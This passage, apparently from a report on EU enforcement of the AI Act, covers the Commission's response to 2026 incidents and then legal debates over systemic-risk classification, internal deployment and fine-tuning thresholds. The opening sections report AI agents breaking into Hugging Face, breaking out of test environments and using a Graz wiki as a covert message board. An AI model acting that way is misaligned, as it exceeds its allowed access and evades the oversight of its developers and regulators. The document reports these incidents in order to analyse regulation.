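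By then the Office was already under pressure over the hacking incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

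A second case raised the question of what counts as undue delay. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen notes that, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's standard or the Code's deadlines.

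The Commission's tone sharpened on 11 September, when Regnier said it was high time for the companies "to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling a model. A recall is still unlikely. The Commission would normally first hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, which gives the EU some technical capacity outside the AI Office.

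In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. That month, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the Office's first requests to the developers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office was also asking about external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Safety and Security chapter covers all these matters.

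The Commission followed up in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has also been preparing the procedure for fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. If these rules are adopted, a company could still be fined in the 2030s for this summer's incidents.

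No such case had formally begun by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

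## Disputed readings of the general-purpose AI rules and the Cambridge Commentary

Lawyers who doubt that the AI Act covers the hacking incidents of 2026 rely on a few phrases in Chapter V and the definitions it uses. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted these phrases. In the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, LawAI tries to set out how a lawyer could reasonably read them.

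### How the Commentary works

A legal commentary explains a statute article by article. LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes the Commentary as the first scholarly commentary devoted entirely to the Act's GPAI provisions. LawAI produces it with the University of Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy, though an earlier version of the announcement named the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as the partner. Christoph Winter is the general editor, and a dozen independent contributors work with LawAI's in-house editors. The Commentary launched in April 2026 with Chapter V, and LawAI plans to add further articles and chapters on a rolling basis.

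The Cambridge Commentary aims to identify where the law is clear and where it is ambiguous, and to give the strongest arguments on each side. Many other commentaries tell the reader which interpretation is correct, or at least which one most lawyers accept. Contributors to the Cambridge Commentary may favour a reading, but they say so explicitly. LawAI's reason for this approach is that firm conclusions may not last while the law and the technology are still changing.

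Setting out both sides helps the AI Office anticipate what a provider's lawyers are likely to argue before it opens a case. A provider can check whether the reading it prefers has sound legal support. But neither learns which reading a court would accept, and a company whose model finishes training next month still has to decide whether to notify the Commission. Presenting two sides of every question may also make weak positions look stronger than they are. However, Winter advised the AI Office on the Code of Practice, so a commentary that argued for a single reading throughout might look like a defence of the regulator.

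*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a preprint written for the Commentary, gives an idea of the Commentary's method. It sets out the arguments for applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally, then the objections, and proposes a way to reconcile them. Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The preprint is labelled "not reviewed yet", so its conclusions are his and not the Commentary's.

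### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, Article 51 provides that a GPAI model "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk if "it has high impact capabilities". The article does not require the model to be risky as well. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately, with conditions about impact and spread, and Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", its model does not present systemic risks.

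Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) conclude in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. They argue that otherwise any of the most advanced models would be classified this way, even one whose guardrails were so good that it posed no systemic risk.

The European Commission takes nearly the opposite view. According to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model belongs to the class from the moment it has the capabilities. The Commission accepts that there may be exceptions, but not for models with good guardrails, because it considers that such models still pose systemic risks, which their providers are managing. The Commission is right about guardrails, because Article 55 exists to make providers maintain them.

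Otherwise a provider could escape the duty to keep its guardrails working by pointing to the guardrails it has today.

The wording of Article 52(2) still partly supports Hacker and colleagues. The "requirement" it refers to is the Article 51 condition that a model have high-impact capabilities. If a model can meet that condition without presenting systemic risks, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk cannot be the same thing. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission does not have to prove the risk each time. The most natural reading is probably that a model's capabilities put it in the class, and the provider can get it out by showing that it presents no systemic risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also tells clients that they can contest the classification on the ground of either capabilities or risk.

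Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. The European Commission expects the company to make this estimate before the main training run starts. In its notification, the company reports the figure and how it calculated it, and may argue against classification. Its Article 55 duties continue while the Commission considers those arguments.

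The company's better argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. If the leading models were trained with ten times as much compute and do far better on benchmarks, the company can submit its own model's scores, or forecasts of them during training. The Commission assesses whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

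The company could instead concede that the model is highly capable but deny that it poses a systemic risk. That argument depends on the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65), which Hacker and colleagues read in three ways. If the phrase refers to types of risk, hardly any risk qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it covers risks from anything an advanced model can do, including writing ordinary text, far more qualify. They conclude, with some regret, that the phrase most likely refers to the level of risk, so a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. The company would therefore have to show that its model gives an attacker little more help than older models do. Such a model is probably not very advanced, so the same evidence would often also support the argument that it is not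 highly capable.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the additional duties end when it informs the company. It can still designate the model later on other criteria, such as how many business users it has. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, whose judgment would be the surest way to settle the dispute. The Commission could also reduce the number of disputes by specifying benchmarks for high-impact capabilities in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

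In the LawAI paper *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Winter defend training compute as a first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk in itself. The notification procedure fits this idea fairly well, since reaching the compute figure starts an inquiry that other evidence can decide. It fits less well when a company never contests the presumption, because the figure alone then determines the company's duties.

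### When do the duties begin?

Article 55 requires providers to assess the systemic risks of developing, selling or using their models. But the definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under a strict reading, a model in development is not yet a GPAI model, so nobody has to assess the risks of developing it.

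The conflict is smaller for a model that the company later releases in the EU. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run and that the provider must assess and mitigate risks from then on. The Act's preamble supports this by calling for measures throughout the lifecycle, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends. A defender of the strict reading would reply that neither a preamble nor non-binding guidelines can create a duty that the definition rules out. On that view, the Commission could object at release that the provider had never assessed the risks of development, but it could not intervene before then.

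The Commission also defines a model broadly, treating anything a provider develops from the same main training run, including later versions, as the same model. If the agents that broke out of their test environments in the 2026 incidents ran on further-trained versions of models already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that those versions were already on the market. The argument would not work for a model from a new training run.

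Models that stay inside the company are a harder case. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes, and developers increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones. Unlike California's Senate Bill 53, the AI Act does not expressly require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

*Recital 97*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission infers that other internal uses count as placing a model on the market. A developer that uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin affects their rights, so the model is covered. If the model is used to write code for a chatbot on sale in the EU, the developer could dispute whether that work is "essential".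 A model used only to run experiments for its successor is probably exempt.

For models with systemic risk, however, the recital adds that they "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This sentence directly follows the exemption for internal processes, so it seems to remove that exemption for the most capable models. The next sentence again excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Read in order, the sentences suggest that the Act covers a systemic-risk model that handles the company's payroll but not one that only does research. But recitals can only help interpret an article, not extend it, and Article 2 applies the GPAI rules only to providers who place models on the EU market.

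Pistillo looks for a firmer basis in the Act's articles. The Act also applies to providers who put an AI system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". An internal coding agent could therefore count as put into service even if no customer ever uses it. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably applies to internal deployment unless the company developed and deployed the model or system solely for scientific research and development. Much would then depend on whether automating work on a company's next product counts as scientific research.

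The argument is stronger for systems than for models, because the rule on putting into service mentions only systems. Applying Article 55 to the coding agent's model again depends on recital 97, which treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider puts a system containing it into service. The phrase "in the Union" is another obstacle if only the developer's staff in California use the agent, although Pistillo also examines a rule that covers systems whose output is used in the EU.

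If the Commission brings a case over the 2026 incidents, a court may have to decide how far the research exclusion reaches. The court might not have to decide how the rules apply to models that a company never intends to release. EU legislators could settle that question by adding a sentence like the one in California's law. LawAI lists the regulation of internal deployment among the topics its Legal Frontiers team might take up.

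### When does a modifier become a provider?

Recital 97 recognises that companies may fine-tune GPAI models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how much a company must change a model to become the provider of a new one. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

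For the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes all of its 500 billion parameters would reach the limit after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens, a third of the original training text. Hardly any company fine-tunes on that scale, and the Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the test. It chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

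A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other GPAI model. Oddly, whether a company counts as a provider can then depend on whether it knows the original figure. Suppose it modifies a model with systemic risk using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the original compute. It is not a provider if it knows the original figure, but it is one if it can neither find out nor estimate that figure, because it has exceeded the substitute limit. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the number.

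A company that exceeds the limit with an ordinary GPAI model only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. With a systemic-risk model, it must notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties. Customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's online interface may not count as modifiers, because the Commission considers who controls the model's weights.

One objection is that compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. This could significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying criterion. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, but companies that had relied on the figure would have reason to complain.

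One argument for the test is that a lower limit could impose a provider's duties on thousands of small companies. The Commission also reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small modifications, including the removal of refusals, and plan for them in its own risk assessment. That division of responsibility is sensible while the original provider still controls the weights, but once it has published them, it can do little about the problems it foresees.

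The Commission can change these figures more easily than it can change the Act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission has already raised the indicative threshold for a GPAI model from 10^22 FLOP in its consultation paper to 10^23. In May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 version, which contains the one-third test. A revision could add a separate test for modifications that remove safeguards, but only the legislators or the Court of Justice could make that test binding.

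### Permanent uncertainty and contradictions

LawAI treats these ambiguities as something careful lawyers can map. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act has made uncertainty a permanent part of the law. He points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with what the best models can do, and that its thresholds are designed to be revised. Each revision will draw on models that have already appeared, so the law will always lag behind. Carey compares this with EU rules on fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape until scientists began to question whether catching the large ones was wise.

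Carey's argument is convincing for the phrase "most advanced". The Commission says the phrase does not refer to a fixed level, and Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem", in which a model can drop out of the class because its rivals improve, even though its own risks stay the same. The Commentary's editors would have to revisit what the phrase covers with every generation of models. But a single judgment could settle whether the Act covers internal use, and the answer would not change when someone releases a better model. Carey also goes too far in claiming that high-impact capabilities can be determined only once a model is on the market or developers have interacted with it, since the Commission accepts forecasts made during training.

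Carey's other main worry is that the companies that build these models help decide, through the Code and their own assessments, what counts as a systemic risk. Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure over those that are harder to measure, such as damage to fundamental rights. The final Code gives some support to this expectation, because risks to fundamental rights are not among the four that signatories must always assess.

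In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2025) examine the basic duties of all GPAI providers, but not the systemic-risk rules. They find contradictions within the Act, between the Act and other laws, and between the Act and the documents meant to explain it. They also think the rules on fine-tuning, open-source models and non-commercial models may leave loopholes.

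Some apparent contradictions disappear on a closer reading, as the one between Article 55 and the definition of a GPAI model largely does for models that reach the market. The Commentary's method is well suited to finding such cases, but it is less useful for real contradictions, which a court or the legislators have to resolve. Veale and Quintais warn that the Code contains omissions and misstatements, some of which may put a company that relies on the Code at risk of breaching the Act.
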